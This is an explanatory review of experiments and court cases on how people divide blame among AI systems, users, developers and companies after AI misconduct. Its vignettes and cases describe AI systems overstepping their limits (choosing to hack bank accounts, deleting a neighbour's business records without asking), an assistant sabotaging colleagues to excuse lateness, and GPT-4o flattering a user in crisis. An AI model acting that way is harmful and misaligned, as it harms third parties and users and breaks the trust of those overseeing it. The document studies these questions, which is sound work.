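People seem to judge an AI more leniently than a person who does the same thing. Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022), in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, took wrongs by AI systems that people had encountered in real life and wrote nearly identical versions with a human culprit. Participants found the humans more wrong, more intentional and more blameworthy. They often described the AI as programmed and so not meaning any harm. Showing participants both versions made no significant difference,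 so the leniency was probably not an oversight.

### Whether a humanlike AI takes blame from the company

If people excuse an AI because it can't intend anything, they should blame it more when it appears to have a mind. Shank and DeSanti found this link but did not vary how humanlike the AI seemed. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, varied this and also asked whether blaming the AI more led people to blame others less.

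In Joo's first study, 180 people each read three of five cases based on real incidents. In one, an AI called Mia in Google Photos labelled pictures of a user's African American friends as gorillas. Participants rated Mia's mind on a seven-point scale, with questions about awareness, planning and emotions. They then divided 100 per cent of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point of perceived mind, the AI's share was about 3.8 percentage points higher and the company's about 3 points lower. The shares of the programmer and the government did not fall significantly. The study was correlational, so it can't show that seeing a mind in the AI caused people to blame it more.

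Joo then ran an experiment with 163 people, using cases about unfair vaccine allocation and the censorship of important news. Half of the conditions gave the AI a personality. In the vaccine case, it was "a tall 30-year-old male" who liked hiking and had a dog, while the control version described it only as an AI. This time participants rated each party's fault separately, from 1 to 7. The personality raised the AI's rating by about two-thirds of a point, but the company's rating did not fall. The other parties' ratings rose slightly, but the increases could have been due to chance.

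The two versions differed in more than personality. In one, the AI "determined the order" in which medical workers got the vaccine, while in the other somebody used a program to determine it. Readers may have blamed the AI more because the wording presented it as the one acting, as headlines about Grok "apologising" did. Joo also named the humanlike vaccine AI Tay, which may have made readers who remembered Microsoft's chatbot think worse of it.

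In Joo's last study, 101 participants considered a case in which an AI showed violent videos to a three-year-old. This time the case also described the company that had funded the AI, the programmer who had built it and the management team that had the final say over the algorithm. In one version, the AI was named Tony and described as "a fun-loving guy who likes to play guitar". Participants again divided 100 per cent of the blame among the parties. They gave more to Tony than to the nameless AI, and less to Tony's company than to the nameless AI's company.

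Both differences were small, and Joo used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. If the description had no real effect, the probability of a difference at least as large would be about 4 per cent for the AI's gain in blame and 4.5 per cent for the company's loss. The more usual two-tailed test would double both figures, putting them above the conventional 5 per cent threshold. The company still received more of the blame than the AI. Joo treats the result as an early sign that companies could use AI as a scapegoat, but urges caution because the result depended on how participants recorded their blame.

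### Separate ratings and divided points

An invented example shows how much the method can matter. Asha reads about a bank's chatbot that insulted a customer who had been teasing it. On separate seven-point scales, she rates the bank's blame 6, the chatbot's 4 and the customer's 2. She then divides 100 points in proportion to those ratings, first between the bank and the customer, then among all three.

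| | Bank | Chatbot | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings, 1 to 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 points, chatbot not listed | 75 | – | 25 |
| 100 points, chatbot listed | 50 | 33 | 17 |

Adding the chatbot lowers the bank's points by 25, although Asha's opinion of the bank does not change. If a more humanlike description then leads her to raise the chatbot's rating from 4 to 6, the bank's points fall again, to 43 (6 out of a total of 14), but she would still give the bank 6 on the separate scale.

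A drop in a company's points can therefore mean that people have begun to excuse the company, or only that they think worse of the AI. Joo's results fit the second explanation better, because the company's share fell in both studies that had people divide points but not in the one that had them rate each party separately. The studies also used different cases, so the results don't settle the matter. A better test would give everyone the same case and change only the question.

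Separate ratings suit moral blame because they let a participant say that two people who planned a fraud together are both wholly to blame. Dividing a fixed number of points is closer to what a jury does when it divides the cost of an injury. But it would be misleading to report that people blame companies less when an AI has a name if the only evidence came from divided points, because any points given to the AI must be taken from another party.

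### Why people blame a developer, a user or a machine

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies, with 1,153 participants in total, that looked for the reasons behind these judgements. The cases involved AI systems that make important decisions about people. The "users" in such cases are those who deploy the system, such as an employer who uses software to sort job applications. They are more like an airline with a chatbot on its website than the people who goaded Tay.

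Some scholars have hoped that AI systems that explain their decisions would help keep humans accountable. Lima and colleagues found that a simple explanation did not change how much people blamed anyone. An openly discriminatory explanation, based on something like race or gender, raised blame for the developer and the user, but not for the AI. Across the three studies, blame for the developer depended mainly on how unfair the decision seemed, while blame for the user depended more on how much harm it caused. Neither had much effect on how people judged the AI.

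Shank and DeSanti had found nearly the reverse: a violation led people to rate the AI as more wrong, but nobody else. The difference between the two questions may explain some of the conflict. People can easily call an AI's choice of contest winners wrong without thinking about how the AI came to make it, but asking them who is to blame leads them to look for someone who could have prevented it. An explanation that mentions race also suggests that a person built the bias in or failed to remove it.

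In their last study, Lima and colleagues tried and failed to vary how autonomous the AI seemed, so they examined the reasons participants had written down instead. Blame depended most on whether a participant thought a machine was a suitable thing to blame. Those who thought so blamed the AI as much as the humans, and those who didn't think so did not blame it.

This finding is less solid than the others because it came from reading explanations after the planned experiment had gone wrong. It is also a little circular, since people who blame machines presumably think machines can be blamed. Still, it is a useful warning that averages can hide disagreement. If half of a group rates an AI's blame at 1 and the other half at 5, the average is 3, even though nobody chose that rating.

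### How much the AI decided for itself

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) found a clear effect of autonomy. British and American participants read that an AI had hacked hundreds of bank accounts after a request from a user. In one version, the user told the AI to make money by breaking into the accounts. In another, the user told it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI chose to hack them. A later study added the developer to both versions.

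Participants rated each party on separate scales from 0 to 100, for blame, for its part in causing the losses and for how well it could have foreseen them. The average ratings for blame were as follows, with between 54 and 81 people reading each version:

| Version of the case | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asked for the hacking, no developer mentioned | 87 | 47 | – |
| AI chose the hacking, no developer mentioned | 50 | 74 | – |
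| User asked for the hacking, developer mentioned | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| AI chose the hacking, developer mentioned | 36 | 68 | 82 |

People mainly blamed whoever had chosen the crime, even when someone else carried it out. Giving the AI autonomy beyond choosing the crime made no difference. Its blame rating stayed at 73 in a further version where it decided for itself that it needed money to gain influence.

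A human who makes the same choice as an AI still gets more blame. Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the vague instruction and Brown decided to hack. Brown's blame was 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it made that decision, consistent with Wilson and colleagues' findings.

The developer scored high on causation as well as blame, at 78 when Brown asked for the hacking and 82 when the AI chose it. Carro and Lagnado think this runs counter to the "responsibility gap", the idea that nobody may be responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous machine does. Their survey shows that people are willing to hold a developer responsible, but it can't establish whether doing so would be fair, which is what philosophers who worry about the gap are asking.

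The developer in these cases had also done something plainly wrong. In one version, it discovered before release that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released the AI anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, it failed to run proper security tests. The studies don't show how people would judge a careful developer.

These versions resemble rival accounts of the same real event. When Musk said that users had manipulated Grok, he was describing something like the version in which the user asks for the offence. Carro and Lagnado's figures suggest that if a company convinced people of this, blame on users would rise from 36 to 88, while blame on the company would fall only from 82 to 78, a difference small enough to be chance. The company would gain little, at least if people already knew that it had been careless.

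Mentioning the developer seems to have reduced Brown's blame. When the AI chose the hacking, his blame fell from 50 to 36, even though the new version also had him leave the AI running while he went grocery shopping, despite the developer saying that users should watch it. The AI's blame did not fall significantly. Brown's blame also fell, to 28, with no change in his actions, when Carro and Lagnado left out the developer but described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out.

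So people may spread blame among the parties on a list even when nothing forces them to. A company that describes its chatbot as a stack of components might draw less blame for the same reason, but this is a guess, because no developer appeared in the version with two parts. Carro and Lagnado also recruited these groups for separate studies, and the average age was 38 in the original one and about 46 and 45 in the later two, so some of the fall in Brown's blame may reflect who took part. The researchers add that their results may not hold in other countries or for other kinds of harm, and that what people report in a survey may differ from what they do.

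### Taking the AI off the list

In November 2026, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested what happens to an AI's share of the blame when people can no longer blame the AI. They trained 199 Americans in what counts as legal fault and had them act as mock jurors. Each read two of four invented cases in which somebody lost $100,000 and sued both the person who had used an AI system and the company that had developed and deployed it. In one case, a restaurant owner asked an AI to fix his slow website, and the AI deleted the business records of a neighbour who shared his server.

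Nguyen and colleagues first had participants divide the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI. They then told participants that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and had them divide it again among the other three.

About 36 per cent of participants found the AI at least partly at fault in at least one case. One person judged it 65 per cent at fault for deleting data "without checking with anyone first" and put no separate blame on the company. Another judged it 35 per cent at fault for the same deletion but said it could do this only "if the parameters from the deployer allow it to".

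Three participants happened to divide the fault identically in a case about a leaked manuscript, and then disagreed about where to put the AI's 15 per cent:

| | Victim | User | Company | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, with the AI listed | 10 | 35 | 40 | 15 |
| Juror A, without the AI | 10 | 35 | 55 | – |
| Juror B, without the AI | 12 | 41 | 47 | – |
| Juror C, without the AI | 25 | 45 | 30 | – |

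Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the company. Juror B raised all the remaining shares in proportion, so the company's 40 points became 47 per cent of the 85 that remained. Juror C reduced the company's share and put more on the victim and the user. Where each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, the company would owe $55,000 under Juror A's figures and $30,000 under Juror C's.

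Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where the AI's fault goes to the victim or the user instead of the company. If the company should absorb all of the AI's fault, there was leakage in 73 per cent of the 97 answers that had given the AI some fault. If it is acceptable to scale up everyone's share, as Juror B did, the figure falls to 27 per cent.

The lower figure is better evidence that people shifted blame toward the victim or the user. Someone who blames everyone proportionally more still thinks the company was slightly more at fault than the user, just as before. The higher figure matters more to anyone who thinks a company should answer for its AI as it would for an employee. One participant expressed that view about another case: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

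In the last round, Nguyen and colleagues taught participants how courts turn percentages of fault into money. Some learned rules with a threshold, where a small change in the percentages can decide whether the victim gets anything. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed such a threshold, so few participants seem to have adjusted their findings to produce the payment they wanted.

The study's design leaves some doubt about the leakage. No participants divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so some of the changes may have come from people reconsidering their first answers. The participants all had a university degree and had passed a test on legal fault, while 94 other people quit before finishing the survey. Real jurors also hear from lawyers and argue with each other. In two of the four cases that Nguyen and colleagues wrote, the company had not contributed to the harm, so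 it was reasonable to put little blame on it.

### Where the results agree and conflict

Many people are willing to blame an AI, but they usually blame it less than the humans involved. The AI was blamed most when it chose a crime that its user had not asked for, and even then a careless developer was blamed more. Joo found the same order when participants divided points of blame among the parties, a method that might have hidden it.

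The results conflict on whether seeing a mind in an AI leads people to blame it. Joo found that it did, while Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link, with correlations of about 0.1 (0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). But Joo asked about the mind of the AI in the case, while Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems that participants used in daily life. A person can be sure that ChatGPT feels nothing and still respond to the description of Tony. Two-thirds of the mock jurors also gave the lowest possible answer to both questions about whether AI feels pain or pleasure, which left little variation to correlate with blame. Joo's finding that a humanlike description raises blame for the AI is therefore still plausible, though the effect was modest.

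There is less evidence that this blame reduces the company's share. In Joo's studies, simple arithmetic may account for the reduction. In the mock-juror study, 26 of 389 answers, or about 7 per cent, clearly shifted blame to the victim or the user. The consumers whom Jimenez Barreto and colleagues studied did not agree on who was to blame. A company that blames its chatbot can't count on the public to blame the company much less, though in a lawsuit even a small shift could cost a victim money.

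### What written cases leave out

Participants in these experiments get the facts from the researchers. Carro and Lagnado spelled out what each party had done to avoid confusion. After Grok's antisemitic posts, the public had to decide which of xAI's and Musk's explanations to believe before deciding whom to blame. Vignette experiments reveal little about that earlier decision, which probably depends a good deal on what people already think of the company. Joo's case about Google Photos named a real firm, so it may have accidentally captured some of the influence of these prior opinions.

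A questionnaire also names possible culprits, and people asked how much an AI is at fault will answer even if blaming it had never occurred to them. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 non-experts. When they spoke generally about chatbots and how they used them, only about a third mentioned any bad behaviour, though more did as the questions became more specific. Some people who read about a chatbot in the news may never wonder whom to blame, and a survey can't count them because asking about blame prompts them to consider it.

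Users also have a history with a chatbot they know. Some of GPT-4o's users had come to think of it as a friend, whereas Tony was described in only a few sentences. Familiarity can also irritate users. One of Banks's interviewees complained that Microsoft's Copilot "feels very needy" and kept appearing where nobody wanted it. Months of affection or irritation might affect blame more than an invented hobby does, but researchers can't create them in a short online study.

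Finally, each of these cases describes a single event. Grok misbehaved repeatedly in 2025, usually after xAI had announced a remedy for the previous episode. People who accepted a stray instruction as an excuse in February may have been much less patient by July. Researchers would have to follow the same people through several episodes to find out.

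## Whether replacing or repairing a chatbot reduces blame

Companies often respond to a chatbot's misconduct by releasing a new version, but researchers do not appear to have tested directly whether this reduces blame. No known experiment has presented all participants with the same misconduct and varied whether the company replaced, renamed or retrained the model. The closest research is on whether one AI's wrongdoing damages the reputation of other AIs, how people react to apologies and promised fixes, and whether a brand suffers less when an algorithm made the mistake.

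### Hazard, repair or punishment

In the invented statement about Pip, the company promised to move everyone to Pip 2. The move could count as removing a hazard, repairing a product or punishing a chatbot, and each requires something different to carry over from Pip to Pip 2.

Replacing Pip removes the hazard even if Pip 2 has nothing in common with it, provided Pip 2 doesn't also tend to insult people. Similarly, a council that fells a rotten tree removes a hazard whether or not it plants another. The company also has to stop people from using Pip. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, outside developers could still use older copies, so any hazard remained in their products.

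A repair has to fix the fault and leave people with the product they had. If the product was ChatGPT, people still had it after the move from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and OpenAI could call the change a repair. But for users who relied on GPT-4o's character, the product was GPT-4o itself, which OpenAI had taken away.

Replacing or repairing a chatbot is a punishment only if the wrongdoer still exists when the penalty falls and, usually, can understand or mind the penalty. It is doubtful that any chatbot meets the second condition. The OpenAI employee who hoped that GPT-4o "dies soon" used the language of punishment, but when he complained that it was badly aligned, he was describing a hazard.

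Someone might also want to hold Pip 2 responsible for what Pip did. That would be fair only if the two were the same agent. A shared name wouldn't be enough, and Pip 2 would perhaps need Pip's weights, memories or character. But the more of these it keeps, the less reason there is to think the hazard is gone.

### Who answers for a discarded version?

A critic could argue that a company that blames a version and then discards it leaves nobody to answer for the wrong. This depends on what answering involves. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, use the philosopher Nick Smith's account of an ideal apology, which has twelve features. Among other things, the person apologising sets out the facts, accepts responsibility, really is responsible rather than a third party, and commits to reform. Applied to Pip, the argument runs as follows:

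1. The company says that Pip was at fault.
2. Whoever answers for a wrong must be responsible for it and able to commit to reform.
3. Pip has gone, so it can't commit to anything.
4. Pip 2 insulted nobody, so it is a third party. An apology from Pip 2 would be like a new tenant apologising for the last tenant's parties.
5. Therefore nobody can answer for the insults.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the company still exists. It trained Pip, released it and kept it online, so it has the standing to accept blame, and it can change how it works. A company can do both while also blaming a particular version. In May 2025, OpenAI blamed an update for ChatGPT's flattery and also said its decision to release that update was wrong.

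The argument does describe what happens when a company blames only the chatbot version. Nobody then answers for the misbehavior, because the company declines to, although it could. The reply also has a limit, because a company can outlast the managers who made a bad decision, and its survival doesn't guarantee that any of them will have to explain it.

The argument is weaker still if the successor comes from the same training process. Suppose Pip was rude because its training rewarded sarcasm, and the company trains Pip 2 with the same reward. Pip 2 isn't to blame for anything Pip wrote, but it may well insult people too, because the cause of the rudeness remains. The company would then deserve more blame than it did the first time, because it had already seen what its training could produce. Smith's ideal requires reform, which here means changing the reward, and only the company can do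 that.

### Whether one AI's wrongdoing counts against others

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, ran two experiments on moral spillover, the spread of a judgement about one member of a group to other members. In the first, 720 Americans read about a chatbot or human assistant in an office with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant downloaded malicious software so that it could use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. The software disrupted its colleagues' work, and many of them were scolded for poor performance. In the other version, the assistant followed standard procedure to download software it needed.

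Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant was to behave immorally, for example by doing something illegal against orders. They then rated chatbot assistants or human assistants in general, depending on which kind they had read about.

The second experiment, with 684 participants, used the same story but named the assistant Ezal. Everyone then rated AIs and humans in general. The table gives the average ratings for immoral behaviour. The ratings of AIs come from people who had read about an AI, and the ratings of humans come from people who had read about a human.

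| Group | After neutral behaviour | After wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first experiment, suspicion spread to both groups of assistants, and the difference between the groups could have been due to chance. In the second, it spread to AIs in general but not noticeably to humans in general. Participants who had read about a misbehaving AI also thought AIs in general deserved less moral concern (3.65, compared with 4.28 after neutral behaviour).

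Manoli and colleagues conclude that people judge AIs more harshly than humans when one of them does wrong. One case of wrongdoing did shift participants' ratings of AIs more than their ratings of humans, because people already know a great deal about human wrongdoing and one more case gives them little reason to change their minds. But the final ratings were still more favorable to AIs. Even after reading about Ezal's sabotage, participants thought AIs in general less likely than humans to behave immorally (3.61 against 4.15).

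The researchers suggest that people see AIs as more like one another than humans are, but did not test this. They also changed several things between the experiments, including the assistant's name and the size of the groups, so it isn't clear why suspicion of humans stopped spreading.

### Why this is not blame passing to a successor

Manoli and colleagues measured what people expect AIs to do, which is different from blame for something that has already happened. A shopkeeper may watch a thief's brother more closely without blaming him for the theft.

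"AIs in general" also includes rivals' products. To show that a successor had inherited something from its predecessor, researchers would have to compare it with an unrelated new model. Suppose people who had not read about Pip rated both Pip 2 and a rival's new chatbot at 2.5 for likely misconduct, while people who had read about Pip rated Pip 2 at 4.5 and the rival's chatbot at 3.6. General suspicion would explain 1.1 points of Pip 2's rise, and its connection with Pip would explain the other 0.9. Manoli and colleagues didn't ask about a successor, so their experiments can't separate these two effects.

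They do cite a closer study, in which Uhlmann and colleagues (2012) found that people held a criminal's biological relatives morally responsible for the crime. It is closer because it concerns responsibility as well as suspicion, and because a successor that shares a chatbot's company and training is more like a relative than AIs in general are. Some blame might therefore pass to a successor, but the study was about human families, and people may not think of models that way.

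Longoni and colleagues ran 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants on mistakes in government welfare programmes. An AI's failure damaged people's opinion of other AIs with similar duties more than a human's failure damaged their opinion of other humans. This too suggests that a successor starts at a disadvantage, although the failures in these experiments were wrong decisions rather than deliberate harm.

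Manoli and colleagues recommend that designers make the differences between AI systems clear, to reduce unwarranted suspicion. A company launching a new model would have an incentive to follow this advice, but doing so would mislead people if the new model came from the same training as the old one.

### Repairing one robot or sending another

*Flailing, Hailing, Prevailing* (Reig, Carter and colleagues, 2021) compared repair with replacement more directly, using robots that had failed at a task. The failed robot either corrected its own error, moved its intelligence into a different body, or called a second robot to take over. In another version, the second robot noticed the failure and stepped in unasked. People trusted the system more and thought it more competent when the original robot recovered, whether in its own body or a different one, than when a second robot took over.

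It's hard to say which of these a new chatbot resembles. A robot that changes bodies keeps its intelligence and gets new hardware, whereas ChatGPT kept its website and name but got a new model when OpenAI introduced GPT-5.

Reig and colleagues also found evidence that two robots seemed more alike when they shared the same socially interactive intelligence. People may therefore connect a successor more closely with the old model's misconduct if the company gives it the old persona. But the experiment measured trust and competence after a mistake, so it doesn't show whom people would blame for a wrong.

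### What apologies can repair

Ashktorab and colleagues asked 162 people to choose between apologies from a chatbot that had made a mistake. In one story, it suggested nursing or teaching to a woman called Alice, who had said only that she liked solving problems and working in teams. In the others, it invented a source and got the time of a booking wrong. The choices were a simple "I'm sorry", an apology that acknowledged the effect on Alice, and one that explained the error.

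Participants preferred explanatory apologies overall, but not for the biased career advice. In that story, the chatbot said its assumption reflected stereotypes "present in my training set", and some people thought it was shifting the blame. Across all three stories, about 12 per cent of those who rejected an explanatory apology complained of excuses or blame-shifting. The complaint was reasonable, because the company, not the chatbot, chooses the training data, and the apology didn't mention the company.

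According to Ashktorab and colleagues, participants distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company as possible culprits. The published categories only partly support this, because the company has no category of its own and developers share one with users. When people explained how much control and responsibility chatbots have, 39 per cent described them as programmed code, 31 per cent pointed to the humans behind them, and 30 per cent said that machines have no consciousness or emotions. One participant called chatbots "nothing more than an elaborate set of code". Someone who thinks this would presumably see replacing a chatbot as a repair and find the idea of punishing it odd.

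The study can't show whether the repair itself helped. In every story the chatbot corrected its mistake and Alice was satisfied, so nobody judged an apology without a repair.

The airline experiment by Jimenez Barreto and colleagues tested a company reply that blamed customers and promised no fix. When the reply expressed no sympathy for customers, readers rated their own sympathy for the airline at 3.27 out of 7 if the news story had blamed customers and 2.48 if it had blamed someone else. When the reply did express sympathy, both ratings were 3.67. The ratings rose even though the airline had repaired nothing and accepted no blame, which is a reason not to treat a better reputation as evidence that a company has dealt with the fault.

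### When a brand's algorithm is at fault

A company that replaces a model often implies that the software was at fault, not its staff. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) examined whether this distinction matters to consumers. In one experiment, 157 Americans read that an electronics retailer had used the phrase "Chinese Virus" in a charity campaign about Covid-19, then apologised and changed the wording. The participants could donate part of their 150-cent payment to the World Health Organization through the retailer. They gave 21 cents on average if they had read that an algorithm designed the advertisement, and 8 cents if they had read that managers designed it.

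The researchers argue that people see an algorithm as less able to intend and act, so they hold it less responsible and react less harshly to the brand. But the brand lost this advantage in several conditions where the algorithm resembled a modern chatbot. The table shows average attitudes towards the organisation; higher scores are more favourable.

| Error | Algorithm to blame | Employees to blame |
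|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets, ordinary algorithm | 4.76 | 4.20 |
| Offensive tweets, algorithm that learns from data | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| University admissions, test scores | 4.46 | 3.99 |
| University admissions, personality | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| Fashion advice, no interaction with customer | 3.82 | 3.37 |
| Fashion advice, interaction with customer | 3.41 | 3.48 |

(The experiment on tweets had only one group that read about employees, so its score appears twice.)

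An algorithm with human characteristics, such as a name, did no better than a person either. A chatbot usually has a name, learned from data and talks with its users, and people often ask it about matters of opinion. Srinivasan and Abi tested these features separately, and each one removed or reversed the algorithm's advantage over a person. In *Sorry, Siri*, an article by Brooks from Srinivasan's university, Srinivasan cites Tay as an example of the risk a company takes in giving a program a name and a personality.

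Srinivasan and Abi found that consumers thought worse of a brand when its algorithm seemed human. This makes it less likely that a company can use a humanlike chatbot as a scapegoat, a possibility Joo's experiments had hinted at. The finding doesn't contradict Joo's results, because Joo measured shares of blame rather than opinions of a brand. A customer can give a chatbot some of the blame and still dislike the company for putting it in charge.

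In these experiments, the researchers told participants as fact that an algorithm or a person had made the error. People reading a real company's statement might suspect that the company had blamed the software to protect itself, and give it less credit.

### What a promised fix adds

Srinivasan and Abi also tested two promises. They told 368 people that Fiat Chrysler had recalled 4.8 million vehicles because of a cruise control fault caused by either an algorithm or employees. Some then read that the company would increase managers' supervision of its manufacturing, and others that it would increase technological supervision.

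*When Algorithms Go Bad How Consumers Respond* (2021), a summary for marketers, reports that consumers were less negative about an algorithm's error when they read that technology supervised the algorithm. Based on this finding, Srinivasan told Brooks that a company that uses technology to supervise its algorithm should advertise the fact, but if it uses people, "it may be wiser to not publicize it".

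That advice is useful for managing reputation, but it is a poor guide to which fix works. Preventing the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, would have required both working software and people who acted on its alarm. The experiment also compared the two promises only with each other, so it can't show that either was better than no promise. It didn't test how people would react to reading that Fiat Chrysler had replaced the algorithm.

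*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a paper on robots that recover from failures, reviews earlier experiments in which apologies, explanations and promises became less effective as failures accumulated. People's trust fell more sharply when a robot broke a promise than after simpler attempts at repair. If the same applies to companies, xAI took a risk in May 2025 when it promised to monitor Grok around the clock. Grok praised Hitler less than two months later. A company would take a similar risk by describing a successor as its safest model yet.

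### The experiment that is missing

Replacing a faulty chatbot can't change what it has already done or excuse its original release, but there are two good reasons for replacement to reduce blame. A company does a further wrong every day it leaves a faulty model in use, and replacement ends that. A quick and expensive fix is also some evidence that the company takes the harm seriously.

A direct test would therefore have to ask separately about the past and the future. Participants could all read that Pip had insulted users. Depending on the version, the company would then keep Pip, rename it, retrain it, or replace it with a model from the same or a different training process. Participants would rate how much they blamed the company for the original insults, how much they blamed Pip and Pip 2, and how likely they thought more insults were.

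If replacing Pip only made people think more insults were less likely, they would be treating replacement as the removal of a hazard. If it also made them blame the company less for the original insults, they would be giving the company credit for its response or forgetting who had released Pip. The group that read about a new name would help to distinguish these explanations. Renaming Pip repairs nothing, so any fall in blame in that group would have to come from the name itself.

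## What courts and regulators decided about responsibility

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's mistake. Later cases are bigger and less settled. Families and American states have sued OpenAI, many of them over GPT-4o, and early rulings in the families' suits addressed procedure, not fault. Several governments acted over Grok within days, some against X or xAI and one only against particular posts.

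### The airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on Air Canada's website said that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of getting the ticket. Moffatt booked at full price and applied for the reduction. The airline refused because its policy, explained on another page of its website, did not allow claims after travel.

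In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but gave no reason. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "remarkable". The decision is best known for this argument, though it was Rivers's interpretation and Air Canada may never have made it explicitly.

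Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on an ordinary page or in a chat. He therefore did not need to decide whether a chatbot can act or mean what it says. Comparing the chatbot to an employee would hardly have helped the airline, since companies are often responsible for what their staff tell customers.

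He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. He ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. He assigned none of the fault to Moffatt, whereas some of the mock jurors in the study by Nguyen and colleagues moved an AI's share of the fault onto the victim.

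The ruling carries little formal weight. Business Law Today notes that it is "not a court decision", and the tribunal's small-claims rulings do not bind courts. Rivers decided the case on written submissions, and the airline, represented by an employee, did not describe how its chatbot worked or produce the contract terms it relied on. A better-prepared defendant might have made the case harder to decide. Other judges can still adopt the reasoning if they find it persuasive. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary by a Canadian lawyer, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

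Rivers considered only the company that had put the chatbot on its website. He did not decide whether an outside supplier of the model, if there was one, should share the cost.

### What Adam Raine's parents allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, which contains allegations rather than findings, was written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC and also lists unnamed employees and investors as defendants.

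The family blames both the chatbot and the people who made decisions about it:

| Allegation | Where it places the fault |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattered and validated a user in crisis | Model |
| It used stored personal details to keep him talking | Memory, a component |
| ChatGPT blocked requests for copyrighted text but did not end conversations about suicide | Safeguards around the model |
| OpenAI dropped a rule that ChatGPT should refuse self-harm requests | Company policy |
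| Altman brought the launch forward to beat Google, which cut months of safety testing to a week | Company and its chief executive |
| OpenAI did not warn users or parents of the dangers | Company |

According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents. If that is right, the software detected the danger, but the company had not arranged a response.

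To support its allegation about flattery, the complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing the April update, which it began releasing almost two weeks after Adam died. The earlier versions he used probably flattered users too, but the family will need other evidence to prove it.

A rule that OpenAI dropped is central to the family's case. The company's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse several kinds of request, including those for self-harm content. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with its Model Spec. Under the Model Spec, ChatGPT was to offer people in distress a space to be heard, suggest crisis services, and not "change or quit the conversation".

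Edelson PC describes the old rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide. The guideline reproduced in the complaint is narrower, covering content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. That clearly includes a request for instructions, but it may not include a teenager saying that life feels meaningless. A flat refusal also might not be safer for someone in distress. A group of clinicians whom the family cites recommended directing the person to human help, rather than just saying "I can't answer that". Neither point explains why ChatGPT would have discussed methods with him, as the family says it did.

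### Evidence from a safer successor

The family also cites information that OpenAI published when it launched GPT-5. GPT-4o had a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-question tests, but scored 73.5 per cent in a test with several rounds of conversation, reported in the GPT-5 system card. In the complaint, the family infers that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions, although it had designed the model for long conversations.

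The lower score is good evidence that GPT-4o had a weakness, but weaker evidence that OpenAI knew about it in May 2024, because the company could have discovered it later. On the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards could be "less reliable in long interactions". Microsoft had said much the same about Bing two and a half years earlier, so the general danger was already publicly known.

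In the complaint, the family calls the parental controls that OpenAI added after the lawsuit "cosmetic" and objects that OpenAI had neither restored the refusal rule nor withdrawn GPT-4o. They argue that OpenAI had already had the safer design and given it up.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and attributed the harm, in whole or in part, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". OpenAI's terms forbade users to ask for advice about self-harm. The company also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts since the age of 11 and that people around him had ignored his appeals for help.

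MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was trying "to find fault in everyone else", including Raine, who had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

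The 100 referrals and the history of suicidal thoughts bear on whether ChatGPT caused the death, and a jury would have to weigh them against the rest of the conversations. The claim that the use was unforeseeable is much weaker. OpenAI's Model Spec included instructions for how ChatGPT should respond to people who talk about suicide, so the company had foreseen such conversations.

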